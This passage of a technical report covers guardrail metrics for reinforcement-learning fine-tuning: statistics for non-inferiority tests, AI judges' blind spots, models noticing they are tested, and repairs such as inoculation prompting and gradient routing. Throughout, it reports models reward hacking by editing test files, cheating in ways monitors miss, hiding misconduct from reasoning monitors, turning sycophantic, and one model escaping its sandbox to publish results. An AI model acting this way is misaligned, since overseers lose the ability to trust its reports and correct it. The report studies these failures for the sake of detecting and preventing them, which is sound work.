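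$$\frac{k\rho}{1 + (k-1)\rho}$$

With $\rho = 0.107$, the fraction is 11% for one test, 55% for ten and 80% for all 33. The correlations between real tests are less uniform. Two of the evaluations, EvilGenie and School of Reward Hacks, measure reward hacking but did not correlate strongly even with each other.

Petrova and Burden (2026), in *Pressure Reveals Character*, found much closer agreement. They tested 24 models from nine developers on 37 kinds of behaviour, such as flattery, privacy protection and sabotage. The average correlation between behaviours was 0.54, and the first component accounted for 60.2% of the variation. At that level of correlation, one test would account for 54% of the variation in the shared tendency, and ten tests together would account for 92%. Self-preservation, however, had a weak negative correlation with the rest.

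The choice of models probably explains part of the gap. OpenAI's models share much of their training, while Petrova and Burden compared models whose scores ranged from 2.9 to 4.7 on a five-point scale. Petrova and Burden's tests also shared a design and a judge, Claude Opus 4.5, which can itself make results agree. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) analysed 53 models on 56 benchmarks from many sources and found that safety benchmarks with the same stated purpose often correlated weakly. Among benchmarks for reasoning, comprehension and refusal, the use of an AI judge was a better predictor of which ones agreed than their stated purpose was.

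Capability is another possible source of agreement. In Petrova and Burden's data, it accounted for about half the variation in the general factor. But *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) compared models within each developer's range and found that the correlations between capability and safety averaged near zero. The companies with the most capable models may simply do more safety training.

Some good qualities trade off against each other. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) needed three factors to describe 134 models on eight safety benchmarks. One factor had refusing harmful requests at one end and answering harmless requests that sound dangerous at the other. Desai and colleagues found the same trade-off. A developer who averaged these scores could fail to notice that a model had only become more cautious.

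These correlations don't show what training will do. Petrova and Burden point out that finished models may do well on many tests because their developers trained for all of them. The health-only run is better evidence that good conduct spreads, because researchers changed one part of training and measured the effect on other behaviour.

### Resistance to later pressure

To test whether good conduct survives attempts to undo it, Jagadeesh and colleagues added a prompt telling each model to give misleading medical guidance. Across five health and mental-health evaluations, the baseline's average score fell from 0.40 to 0.14, while the trained model's fell from 0.46 to 0.34. A prompt asking for careful guidance raised both models' scores by about the same amount, so the trained model hadn't just become less responsive to instructions.

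They also fine-tuned models on bad medical advice and measured the change in each score:

| | Model before reinforcement learning | Trait-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | −0.35 | −0.31 |
| HealthBench Professional | −0.30 | −0.21 |
| General misalignment | −0.36 | −0.08 |
| Questions about alignment | −0.46 | −0.07 |
| Compliance with OpenAI's rules | −0.27 | −0.16 |

The trained model learnt to give bad medical advice nearly as readily as the comparison model, but its conduct in other areas worsened much less. The comparison model had no reinforcement learning at all, so ordinary reinforcement learning might give the same protection. Jagadeesh and colleagues acknowledge this, and call for tests with stronger attacks, longer fine-tuning and other model families. They warn that a method that entrenches good traits could also entrench bad ones.

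Later training that rewards misconduct is a harder test of whether good conduct lasts. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) trained GPT-OSS-20b to follow a short constitution, using documents, examples and reinforcement learning. They then rewarded the model for answering harmful requests rewritten as mathematics problems. After 60 updates, it gave harmful answers to 60% of such requests, compared with 82% for the original model after the same training. By 120 updates, the two models' rates were about equal. Continuing to reward the model for following the constitution on other prompts limited its rate to 65%.

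Similarly, the models with a constitution still learnt to cheat when trained on coding tasks that rewarded cheating. But they cheated less than the original model on text tasks unlike those in training, and learning to answer harmful requests barely increased their lying on a separate test. This matches the pattern in the table above. In both studies, earlier training in good conduct limited the spread of misconduct more than it prevented the behaviour that later training targeted.

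The constitution also changed how the models justified harmful answers. Before 92% of these answers, they reasoned that their rules didn't apply, for example because a makeshift knife was only a small weapon, compared with 34% for the original model. Automated monitors also caught a smaller share of the constitution-trained models' cheating. A developer who adds further reinforcement learning after training for good conduct should therefore repeat the conduct tests and check the monitors afterwards, because the model may have learnt to argue that its values don't apply, even if it can still explain them.

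## Choosing guardrail metrics and setting their limits

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

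The update combined several changes, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In an early assessment, OpenAI said it believed that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check, and that user ratings sometimes favour agreeable answers. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately. OpenAI didn't report how much the ratings contributed.

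Before the release, OpenAI's offline evaluations, which run a model on stored test questions, generally looked good. In a small A/B test, which compares users of the new version with users of the old one, people seemed to like the update. But some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. No release test measured sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time. OpenAI relied on the positive results and released the update, which it later said was the wrong decision.

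The A/B test was a poor check on this reward because its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback that training had rewarded. Flattery that won more approval would have improved both the reward and the test's ratings.

OpenAI then added sycophancy tests to its release process. It also decided that problems such as hallucination, deception and personality could block a launch, even when A/B results are good and the only evidence against the model is indirect or comes from testers' judgement. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. A better reward may make sycophancy less likely, but detecting an increase still requires a separate measure with a limit.

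### One rule for the whole decision

Schultzberg and colleagues combine such measures into a single release rule. The basic rule allows a release only if at least one success metric (a metric the change is supposed to improve) improves significantly and every guardrail test rules out a loss as large as its margin. They explain that Spotify's full rule also blocks a release if any metric significantly worsens or the experiment itself looks faulty.

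Success metrics need the usual correction for running many tests. If a gain on any one of five metrics is enough to release a model, a lucky result on one could trigger a release, so each test gets a 1% false-positive rate instead of 5%. Guardrails don't need this correction, because the model has to pass all of them. If training has made a model less truthful by more than the margin, the model has at most a 5% chance of passing the truthfulness test, and adding four more guardrails can't raise its chance of passing them all.

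The extra guardrails do make it harder for a good model to pass. Suppose each guardrail test has 80% power, meaning that it passes a harmless model 80% of the time. If the tests are independent, a harmless model passes all five only 33% of the time, and all ten only 11% of the time. To keep the risk of rejecting a good model below $\beta$ with $G$ guardrails, Schultzberg and colleagues allow each test a risk of

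$$\frac{\beta}{G+1}$$

where the extra 1 accounts for the success test. They simulated a real improvement with five success metrics and five guardrails, all independent. Without corrections, the full rule approved it 26% of the time. With them, it did so 86% of the time, above the target of 80%.

A common shortcut is to release a model unless the data show that it has become worse. Zhang, Wu and Qian (2026), in *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback*, calculate the risk for a model with a true loss of 20 points, given a margin of 5 points and a standard error of 10 points. The shortcut releases this model 56% of the time, while a non-inferiority test releases it less than 0.1% of the time.

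The shortcut also becomes easier to pass as the number of tests grows, if the evaluator applies the usual correction for multiple testing to each test for harm. Zhang and colleagues simulated a model that was slightly beyond its limit in one of 32 areas and better in all the others. With 512 test items per area, the model passed the shortcut in 99.7% of trials and the non-inferiority test in 2.6%.

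### How many test items a margin needs

Suppose a model scores 90% on a test of following instructions both before and after training, with a different set of 1,000 items each time. The standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.9 \times 0.1}{1000} + \frac{0.9 \times 0.1}{1000}} = 0.0134$$

or 1.34 points. A one-sided test at the 5% level subtracts 1.645 standard errors from the observed difference of zero, which gives a lower bound of −2.2 points. If the margin is 2 points, the model fails, although its score hasn't changed. With this much data, even a model that training had left exactly as good would pass only 44% of the time.

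The number of items needed is

$$n = \frac{(z_\alpha + z_\beta)^2\, v}{m^2}$$

where $m$ is the margin and $v$ is the variance of the score difference for one item, here 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18. For a 5% false-positive rate, $z_\alpha$ is 1.645, and for 80% power, $z_\beta$ is 0.84. The answer is about 2,780 items for each model. With five guardrails and a success metric, each test needs 96.7% power, which raises $z_\beta$ to 1.83 and the number of items to about 5,450.

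Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends giving both models the same items and analysing the difference on each one. This removes much of the noise, because an item that is hard for one model is usually hard for the other. When the two scores are equal, $v$ becomes the share of items that exactly one model gets right. It would be 18% if the models' answers were unrelated. If it is 9%, the requirement halves:

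| | Different items for each model | Same items for both |
|---|---|---|
| One guardrail, 80% power | 2,780 each | 1,390 |
| Five guardrails and a success metric, 80% power overall | 5,450 each | 2,720 |

The saving in new test items is larger than it appears in the table, because a single paired guardrail needs 1,390 items in total, while two separate sets need 5,560.

Asking each question several times also helps. In one of Miller's examples, a test with 198 questions can reliably detect a difference of 13.2 points with one answer per question and 7.5 points with ten. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) finds that combining pairing with averaging can make it possible to detect differences several times smaller. Related questions provide less evidence than the same number of independent ones. In DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, treating the questions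 as independent made the standard error a third of its correct size. *Beyond Point Estimates* (2026) adapts the paired non-inferiority test to such grouped data.

These sample sizes assume that training does no damage. If the true drop is 1 point, only 1 point remains before the 2-point limit, and the test needs about four times as many items. Small groups are a particular problem. In an experiment with handwritten digits, Zhang and colleagues had only 35 to 37 test items per digit and a 3-point margin. Every new model they proposed failed their test, including some with better average accuracy than the old one.

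An evaluator can check the calculations by running each guardrail twice on an unchanged model. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026), a study of how fine-tuning changes behaviour, reports that two such runs typically differed by about 3 points on 180 questions. The AI judge accounted for only 2% to 16% of the noise in comparisons between models, so adding questions would have reduced the noise more than using a better judge.

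### A guardrail for each kind of failure

Tests of conduct agree only weakly with each other, so no single test can represent the rest. An average can also hide a change. In Kaplan's preliminary run, fine-tuning on harmful medical advice clearly changed two of the seven kinds of conduct tested, but the overall score stayed the same.

No standard list of guardrails exists for reinforcement-learning fine-tuning. This report's own table matches each kind of failure in the evidence to a measurement.

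| Failure | What to measure | On what data | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| The score rises but quality doesn't | Blind human grades | Fresh problems of the trained kind | At regular points in training and before release |
| Other skills decline | Change in points on each test, and KL divergence | Tasks at graded distances from training, and ordinary requests | At regular points and before release |
| Rare solutions disappear | Pass@k, at the number of attempts the product will make | Problems written after the model's data cutoff | Before release or another round of training |
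| The model guesses or sounds too sure | Wrong answers, abstentions and calibration error | Answerable and unanswerable questions in several subjects | At regular points and before release |
| Refusals shift | Harmful requests answered and harmless ones refused | Both kinds of request, in varied wording | At regular points and before release |
| Flattery grows | How often the answer changes to suit the user | Pairs of prompts that differ only in the user's opinion | At regular points and before release |
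| An agent works carelessly | Errors per 100 steps, changes outside the task, working tool calls | Saved trajectories, both successful and failed | Throughout training |
| The model cheats | Cheating visible in the record of actions | Familiar loopholes, new loopholes and impossible tasks | Throughout training and before release |
| The model misbehaves for a grade | False reports about its own work | The same task with no grader, a fair grader and a bad one | Before release |
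| The judge misses harm | Harm found by people | A random sample of answers the judge passed | During training and before release |
| The model recognises tests | How often its reasoning mentions being tested | Conduct tests and real requests | With every conduct test |
| A rare, severe failure occurs | Number of confirmed cases | Stress tests and a search of all saved trajectories | Throughout training and before release |

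Some rows don't apply to a narrow product, such as tool-call checks for a model that only answers questions. The tests also need checking for cheating, since NIST, the US standards agency, warns that evaluation tasks can contain loopholes.

Guardrails should cover every setting in which people will use the model. Kaplan fine-tuned copies of Qwen3.5-9B on 6,000 medical answers, some of them harmful, and tested whether each copy would take opportunities to expand its own resources or access. When 75% of the training answers were harmful and the model reasoned before replying, it gave the acceptable answer only 1.2 points less often than a copy trained on correct advice, a difference within the noise. With reasoning switched off, the gap grew to 30.4 points, and the model gave harmful answers to 42% of new medical questions, compared with 2% when it reasoned.

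This gap came from supervised fine-tuning on deliberately harmful data, and reinforcement learning may not produce one as large. But customers often shorten or disable reasoning to save money, so a developer who tests only the default setting could miss a change that those customers will see.

### Choosing a margin and fixing it before training

A margin should reflect how much harm is acceptable, which is easier to judge if the developer converts the margin into a number of incidents. Suppose an agent performs a million tasks a month and makes false claims about its work in 3% of them. A 2-point margin would allow that rate to rise to 5%, adding 20,000 tasks with false claims each month. If that is too many, the developer needs a smaller margin, even if that means collecting more test data. Halving the margin requires four times as many test items.

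When the starting model is already poor, the developer also needs an absolute limit, because a model that lies in 30% of its reports could lie just as often after fine-tuning and still pass a non-inferiority test. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) shows how to test such a limit with an imperfect AI judge. Suppose the judge detects 80% of failures and wrongly flags 5% of good answers. If the true failure rate is 4%, the judge will flag 0.8 × 4% + 0.05 × 96% = 8% of answers. A developer with a limit of 4% should therefore compare the judge's figure with 8%, and allow for uncertainty in the judge's error rates.

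Margins shrink in the same way. A true rise of 2 points appears as (0.80 − 0.05) × 2 = 1.5 points in this judge's results, so the margin to use is 1.5 points.

Developers should set these limits before training, when nobody knows which one will be inconvenient. After a successful run, a 3-point loss can easily look acceptable even if the limit was 2 points. OpenAI had to decide how much weight to give its testers' unease after it already had encouraging numbers from users. It could have written a rule beforehand, for example to delay the launch if two experts reported the same concern, until someone had measured the problem.

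Choosing among many saved versions of a model creates a similar problem. Zhang and colleagues simulated 100 candidates that were all slightly beyond their limit. When they tested each one at the 5% level and released any that passed, a harmful model got through in 97.5% of trials. Dividing the 5% by the number of candidates reduced this to 3.0%. Neighbouring versions from one training run resemble each other more than these simulated candidates did, so the real risk is probably smaller. The simplest solution is to choose one version using development data and test it once on fresh items.

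Small permitted losses can also accumulate. Five updates that each lose 1.9 points would all pass a 2-point limit, but together they lose 9.5. Comparing every update with a fixed older model, as well as with its immediate predecessor, prevents this.

### Keeping guardrails out of the reward

A guardrail provides independent evidence only if training doesn't optimise it. Suppose a developer penalises every false claim that a truthfulness judge detects. The judge will detect fewer if the model becomes more truthful, but also if the model learns to phrase false claims in ways the judge misses. Ward and colleagues saw the second outcome when their models learnt to cheat in ways their monitor couldn't detect. Baker and colleagues, whom Kaplan cites, penalised a model whenever a monitor caught misconduct in its written reasoning, and the model learnt to keep misbehaving while its reasoning looked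 innocent.

Developers can still reward truthfulness if they also measure it in a different way. The reward might come from a judge that reads an agent's final report, while the guardrail compares the report with the saved commands on a different set of tasks. If a model fails the guardrail and developers add that check to the reward, they need a new guardrail for the next run.

If a judge supplied the training reward, its faults may not affect the old and new models equally, because training may have moved the new model's remaining faults into the judge's blind spots. Kaplan argues that a judge's faults affect both models equally and so don't matter in a comparison, except when a change falls entirely within the judge's blind spots. That assumption is reasonable when the judge wasn't used in training.

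### Harm that a judge doesn't see

Lee, Moon and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Jev-as-a-Reward* with Jev, a commercial judge that gives the probability that an answer is harmful. Such judges are cheap, and a common arrangement sends only their uncertain verdicts to a stronger model, so harmful answers that the cheap judge confidently passes don't get rechecked. On human-labelled answers, Jev confidently passed 30 of 267 harmful ones (about 11%) and never confidently flagged a harmless one.

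Training against a judge like this can go in two directions. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers to harmful requests:

| | Before training | Less harm, mostly unseen | More unseen harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers the judge catches | 90 | 4 | 5 |
| Harmful answers the judge passes | 10 | 6 | 30 |
| Harm rate according to the judge | 9.0% | 0.4% | 0.5% |
| True harm rate | 10.0% | 1.0% | 3.5% |

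The judge's figures for the two trained models are almost the same, although training reduced the harm that the judge misses in one model and tripled it in the other. Lee and colleagues call the first pattern concentration and the second escape.

One study trained small Llama and Qwen models with GRPO and measured harm with two judges not used in the reward. When the reward was the probability that an answer was safe, the amount of harm that another judge, Jev, confidently passed as safe fell in all 11 runs, according to the main outside judge. The drop was significant in seven of them. In the main Llama run, it fell from 1.48% to 0.54% of answers to harmful requests. Harm that Jev could detect usually fell faster, so Jev missed a growing share of the harm that remained.

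Lee and colleagues then kept the same judge but rounded its verdict to 1 or 0. In both Llama runs with this reward, the harm that Jev confidently passed rose by 1.5 and 1.7 points. A likely reason is that an answer with a 49% probability of harm now received full reward, the same as a perfectly safe one. Yet on HarmBench, a standard safety benchmark, the models' rate of harmful answers fell from 28.7% to about 16.5%, so a developer relying on that benchmark would have seen only an improvement.

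The rise was concentrated in medical and mental-health requests, where it reached 5.2 and 6.7 points. Lee and colleagues looked for this pattern only after seeing the results, and their second outside judge found no significant change on those requests. The pattern is still a good reason to report a safety guardrail separately for each important subject.

Adding another AI judge helps less than it would if the judges made unrelated errors. Two open safety classifiers each missed about half of the 30 harmful answers that Jev had confidently passed. If their errors were unrelated to Jev's, each would have missed about three. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) likewise finds that cheap judges of this type and language models make mistakes on the same cases. When people checked answers from the end of Lee and colleagues' training, they labelled ten of Jev's confident passes as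 harmful. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 caught only one of the ten.

Those ten cases are weak evidence, because the two human annotators often disagreed and never agreed that any case was harmful. The outside judges also flagged too many answers. Of the answers that the main outside judge flagged but Jev confidently passed, people considered only 13% harmful. People therefore need to check both flagged and passed answers, including a random sample of those the judge passed. If the judge passed 5,000 answers and reviewers find 3 harmful ones in a random sample of 300, it probably missed about 50.

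### Models that notice they are being tested

Guardrail results can also be misleading when a model behaves differently in tests than in real use. In *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026), 12 models read transcripts and judged whether each came from a test or from real use. Given one of each, a model would rate the test as more test-like 76% to 89% of the time, and newer models did better than older ones from the same company. The study measured only whether models can recognise tests, so it doesn't show that they behave differently when they do.

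Evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they suspect a test. OpenAI reports that awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of alignment evaluations. *SayDo* (2026) tests language models on unsafe requests, including in simulated robot control. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes where its reasoning suggested it suspected a test and in 39% of the others, though the two groups may have differed in other ways. In one episode, the model reasoned that the correct response might be to refuse, then acted unsafely anyway. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites one experiment in which adding or removing thoughts about being tested changed how often models acted covertly, and another in which doing so had at most a small effect.

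Even a modest effect of test awareness on behaviour matters if awareness changes during training. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that Claude Sonnet 4.5's stated awareness of being tested rose from 20% to 80% during training. Suppose a model misbehaves 5% of the time when it suspects a test and 20% of the time otherwise. The same rise in awareness would lower measured misconduct from 17% to 8%, even if the model's behaviour with real users stayed the same.

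Developers can monitor this by comparing how often a model mentions being tested during evaluations with how often it does so in real use, as Reflection does for its Beam model. A much higher rate during evaluations means the evaluations look artificial. Evaluations can also overstate misbehaviour. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) cites a study of Gemini agents in which more realistic settings and fewer nudges to misbehave reduced measured sabotage to almost nothing.

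Real conversations make the most realistic tests. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed, cut each one off after a user's message, and had an unreleased model write the next reply. When asked to identify tests, GPT-5.2 flagged at least 98.9% of the trajectories from each group of traditional evaluations, compared with 5.4% of real conversations. The rate for simulated conversations was within a factor of 2.6 of the rate for real ones.

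When the frequency of a type of disallowed content changed by at least half between models, the method correctly predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time, compared with 54% for OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts. For GPT-5.4, its estimates were no better overall than assuming no change from the previous model, partly because little changed.

Its largest error concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator but acts as if it had searched for something. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real figure was 35.2. They attribute most such errors to differences between the simulation and the real product. Still, an automated review of simulated replies would have revealed this behaviour before it reached users in GPT-5.1, even though no existing guardrail covered it.

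### Rare failures that averages hide

A replay of a million conversations has only about a 10% chance of including a failure that occurs once in 10 million. Averages are even less useful for detecting rare failures. Suppose training halves an agent's rate of minor mistakes from 10% to 5%, but raises the rate at which it deletes a customer's data from 1 in 10,000 tasks to 1 in 1,000. The total error rate falls by almost 5 percentage points, even though the agent is ten times as likely to delete a customer's data.

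A margin in percentage points doesn't work for rare events, because a 2-point margin would let a failure rate of 0.1% grow to 2.1%. The limit has to be a multiple of the original rate or a maximum number of cases. Ruling out a doubling of a 0.1% rate with 80% power takes about 12,400 attempts by each model. Widespread use makes even smaller rates important. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time of the GPT-4o update, so if each had only one conversation a week, a failure in one conversation per million would have occurred 500 times a week.

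Evaluators can find rare failures more easily by testing the situations where those failures are most likely. If only 1% of an agent's tasks give it permission to delete data, testing only those tasks should reveal 100 times as many unauthorised deletions per test. If 3,000 such tests produce no unauthorised deletions, the failure rate on those tasks is probably below 0.1%, or less than 1 in 100,000 across all tasks. This estimate holds only if the test tasks are typical of the real ones and the agent cannot delete anything during the other 99%.

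For the most severe failures, the limit should be zero, so that a single confirmed case stops the release. Someone then has to find out what caused it, because the count alone is a poor measure of the danger. One failure in 3,000 attempts is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 1 in 120,000 to 1 in 540.

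## Repairing a failed run and releasing in stages

Take the agent that performs a million tasks a month and makes false claims about its work in 3% of them. Suppose training raises its pass rate from 40% to 52%, but in a test of 2,000 tasks per model its rate of false claims rises from 3% to 7%. That 4-point rise exceeds the limit of 2 points, so the team can't release this version.

Before repairing anything, the team should check that the test was large enough to show that the model really got worse. Here the 95% interval for the rise runs from 2.7 to 5.3 points, so the model did get worse.

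Results from versions saved during training show when the damage began, and the failed trajectories usually show how it happened. Together they suggest which repair to try first. The table starts with the most direct repair.

| What the team finds | First repair to try |
|---|---|
| The reward pays for the bad behaviour | Fix the reward or the environment |
| The guardrail worsened late, after most of the gain | Go back to an earlier version |
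| Many unrelated behaviours drifted a little | Strengthen the KL penalty |
| The failure occurs on tasks missing from training | Widen the training mix |
| Nothing in training favours the failed quality, and a good measure of it exists | Add it to the reward |
| The model cheats in ways that nobody can reliably detect | Change what it learns from cheating |

### Fixing the reward or the environment

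*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) compared several repairs on one 7-billion-parameter model. The model was supposed to solve Countdown puzzles by filling in a solution file, but it could also edit the test file that determined its reward. Before reinforcement learning, it was trained to imitate about 15,600 examples from a stronger model, roughly 190 of which contained cheating. After reinforcement learning, it cheated on 96% of puzzles.

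| Repair | Cheating | Puzzles really solved |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the cheating examples before reinforcement learning | Near zero | About 78%, the highest |
| Subtract a penalty for tampering with files | Below 20% | Recovered and kept improving |
| Forbid tampering in the prompt, milder wording | Below 20% | About 40% |
| Forbid tampering in the prompt, stricter wording | Below 20% | None |
| Inoculation prompting (explained below) | Below 20% | Fell, then partly recovered |

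Removing the examples worked best, but someone had to check each one against the correct answer, which takes much more work for legal advice than for arithmetic.

The work takes much longer at a large company. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company froze changes to its reinforcement-learning environments for about a month in April. The company flagged over 10% of the environments in its production mix for problems including exploitable rewards and broken tasks, and readmitted them only once their owners had fixed them. Some flawed environments still got through, partly because human reviewers had dismissed correct warnings as false alarms.

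### Going back to an earlier version

In February 2026, Anthropic discarded three days of reinforcement learning on Claude Mythos Preview. The model had started writing notes to "the reviewer" on tasks that never mentioned one. It was also earning a reward meant for honesty by adding excessive caveats.

Going back to an earlier version discards the computation and any real progress made since then. It also leaves the cause in place, so the same training would probably produce the same habits again. Anthropic changed the environments before it resumed training. A team that doesn't plan to train further can release the earlier version, provided it passes the guardrails. This is only possible if the team saved versions often enough and tested them along the way.

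### Strengthening the KL penalty

A larger KL coefficient limits both intended and unintended changes. In the idealised Fibonacci example, doubling the coefficient from 0.5 to 1 would cut the trained model's pass rate from 71% to 48%, but correct programs would not become more common relative to those that store the expected values. A stronger penalty is therefore better suited to reducing general drift than to fixing a loophole.

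The penalty may also make a model's reasoning less faithful. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, the UK AI Security Institute study described earlier, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) trained four models with coefficients of 0, 0.005 and 0.02. In two pairs of runs that differed only in the coefficient, the run with the larger penalty had more unfaithful reasoning. The model would work through the problem honestly in writing, then submit a cheat that its reasoning hadn't mentioned.

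One possible explanation is that the penalty adds up over every token, so changing a long piece of reasoning incurs a larger total penalty than changing a few lines of code. Golechha and colleagues don't claim that the penalty was the cause, because they had so few runs. But a developer who raises the penalty should check that the model's reasoning still matches its actions, especially if a monitor relies on that reasoning.

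### Widening the training mix

When a run fails on a quality that its training tasks never rewarded, new tasks can reward it. For example, training on Shi and colleagues' unanswerable problems made most of their models decline to answer far more often, though mathematical accuracy fell somewhat.

Training on easier problems can also reduce cheating, because the model can earn reward honestly more often. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, trained a 4-billion-parameter model on programming problems whose tests it could overwrite. When the model could initially solve 20% of the problems, it learnt to cheat in all ten runs. When it could initially solve 49%, it learnt to cheat in six of ten, and cheating began about 70 updates later on average. Doubling the length of the easier runs changed little. Cheating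 was still common on the easier problems, so this repair works best alongside another.

Anthropic's models had sometimes read evidence selectively to justify carrying on with a task. Anthropic found that adding more environments that train good conduct reduced such reasoning on a held-out test. But each added environment takes computation away from the target skill and may have loopholes of its own.

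### Rewarding the quality that failed

A penalty for bad behaviour works only as well as the method used to detect it. In Khalifa and colleagues' puzzles, every cheat changed a file, which a program can detect by comparing the file before and after. Larger penalties also reduced cheating on a separate set of programming problems, from 38% of passing solutions to 15%.

Ward and colleagues used the same kind of puzzle with a monitor that could detect only one of three ways to cheat. A penalty eliminated the detectable kind, but the model then cheated in another way on about 26% of puzzles. A developer who trusted the monitor would have concluded that the cheating had stopped.

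A detector's accuracy before training is a poor guide to how well it will work once training starts. Wong and colleagues simulated monitors that made random errors and were right 70% or 90% of the time. These monitors did at least as well as real ones of similar or higher accuracy, because random errors have no pattern for a model to learn.

Real monitors can improve a great deal. Wong and colleagues used a more capable judge, flagged answers on weaker suspicion and added easier problems. In a medical task that partly rewarded agreeing with a patient's wrong guess, this cut sycophantic answers by 23 points with no loss of accuracy. In a biography task that rewarded including many facts, the original judge did not reduce invented ones, but the improved set-up cut the hallucination rate by 86 points. A classifier reading the model's internal activity cut that rate by only 9 points, even after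 similar improvements. The improved set-up requires a more expensive judge for every attempt and penalises more good answers.

### Changing what the model learns from cheating

When a developer can't close every loophole or detect every cheat, inoculation prompting is meant to limit what the model learns from cheating in training. The developer tells the model in the training prompt that exploiting the tests is acceptable or even wanted. Cheating is then a way of following instructions, so rewarding it should do less to make the model dishonest in general. The developer removes this instruction before release.

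In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) tested this on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, with five training runs per condition. Models that learnt to cheat without the special prompt scored between 0.25 and 0.36 on a combined measure of misconduct, while those that learnt to cheat with it scored about the same as models that had never learnt to cheat. Jose and Stastny add that inoculation prompting was the most reliable remedy MacDiarmid and colleagues tried in Anthropic's 2025 experiment.

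They also tried training the model beforehand on about 56,000 invented documents that described reward hacking as compatible with good conduct. The model then described reward hacking favourably, but after learning to cheat it scored between 0.37 and 0.55, worse than with no remedy. Its statements about reward hacking were therefore a bad predictor of how later training would affect it.

Inoculation doesn't always work. Golechha and colleagues, with one run per prompt, saw no clear benefit in a 7-billion-parameter model, and prompts that encouraged cheating made the model start cheating sooner. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) warns that common interventions can hide broad misconduct until something in the context triggers it. After using inoculation, a developer should repeat the conduct tests with prompts that resemble the training prompts.

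Ward and colleagues' method, gradient routing, instead confines what the model learns from cheating to parts of the network that the developer can delete. They add two sets of new neurons to an existing model. Ordinary attempts update both sets, but an attempt that the monitor flags updates only the second, which the developer removes after training. The monitor doesn't affect the reward, so avoiding detection doesn't earn the model a higher one.

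On the Countdown puzzles, the full network used the detectable cheat up to 38% of the time. With the second set removed, cheating of every kind fell to nearly zero, and the model's solve rate was about 16 points higher than before training. The undetectable cheats never became common, probably because a model that already cheats in one way gains little from finding another.

The deletion can also remove useful skills, and performance on the intended task was often lower than with a simple penalty. If the model cheats on every attempt, it has no honest success to learn from. The method also needs some training with the second set switched off, ideally on tasks without loopholes. Without this step, performance fell to near zero in two of six toy environments. Ward and colleagues haven't tested the method with a language model as the monitor, which is what most developers would use.

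### Replacing a guardrail after using it

A team that has used a guardrail to choose between repairs needs fresh test items for the final check, as it would after choosing among saved versions. Fresh items aren't enough if the guardrail's measure has become part of the reward, because the model may have learnt what the measure misses. Switching to another AI judge may not help much. In some of Wong and colleagues' runs, accuracy fell by 43% for the judge used in training and by 30% to 34% for three judges the model had never trained against. A better replacement uses another kind of evidence, such as hidden tests, the record of commands, or people who inspect the finished work. The old guardrail is still worth running because it can still reveal a problem, even when passing it is weak evidence that the model is sound.

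Training can also accidentally make a safeguard unreliable. Anthropic discovered that configuration errors had caused a fraction of its runs to train on the model's written reasoning. The company tries hard to avoid this because it could teach a model to hide what it is doing. Before treating a measure as independent, a team should check that no part of the training software feeds it into the reward.

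### Releasing to a few users first

Tests can't anticipate every request, so the first users also test the new version, and the fewer there are, the less harm a missed fault can do. Suppose a system handles a million tasks a month, and a new version wrongly deletes files once in 10,000 tasks. If the new version handles 1% of the tasks, the team should expect one such deletion in the first month and has a 63% chance of seeing at least one. If it handles all of them, the team should expect about 100.

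OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a limited internal release of a model that could work on one problem for a very long time and kept going where earlier models had stopped. It was told to post some results only to the company's Slack, but it spent an hour finding a way out of its restricted environment and published them on GitHub, as the benchmark's instructions specified. Existing evaluations had missed this kind of behaviour.

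OpenAI paused access and built new evaluations from the failures. It trained the model to remember instructions better over long tasks, and added a monitor that reads the whole trajectory and can pause the work. It then replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. It restored limited access and, several weeks later, had seen no serious circumvention. The safeguards also interrupt users more often, and OpenAI has been working to reduce these interruptions.

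During a limited release, the old model should handle a random share of the same work, because volunteers and early adopters may bring different tasks from other users. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI made a similar comparison by simulation on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. It found that Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol.

The new model also has to meet the absolute limits. In Anthropic's re-creation of a security exercise that had gone wrong, Claude Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. That is a large improvement, but a 30% rate is still far above any sensible limit.

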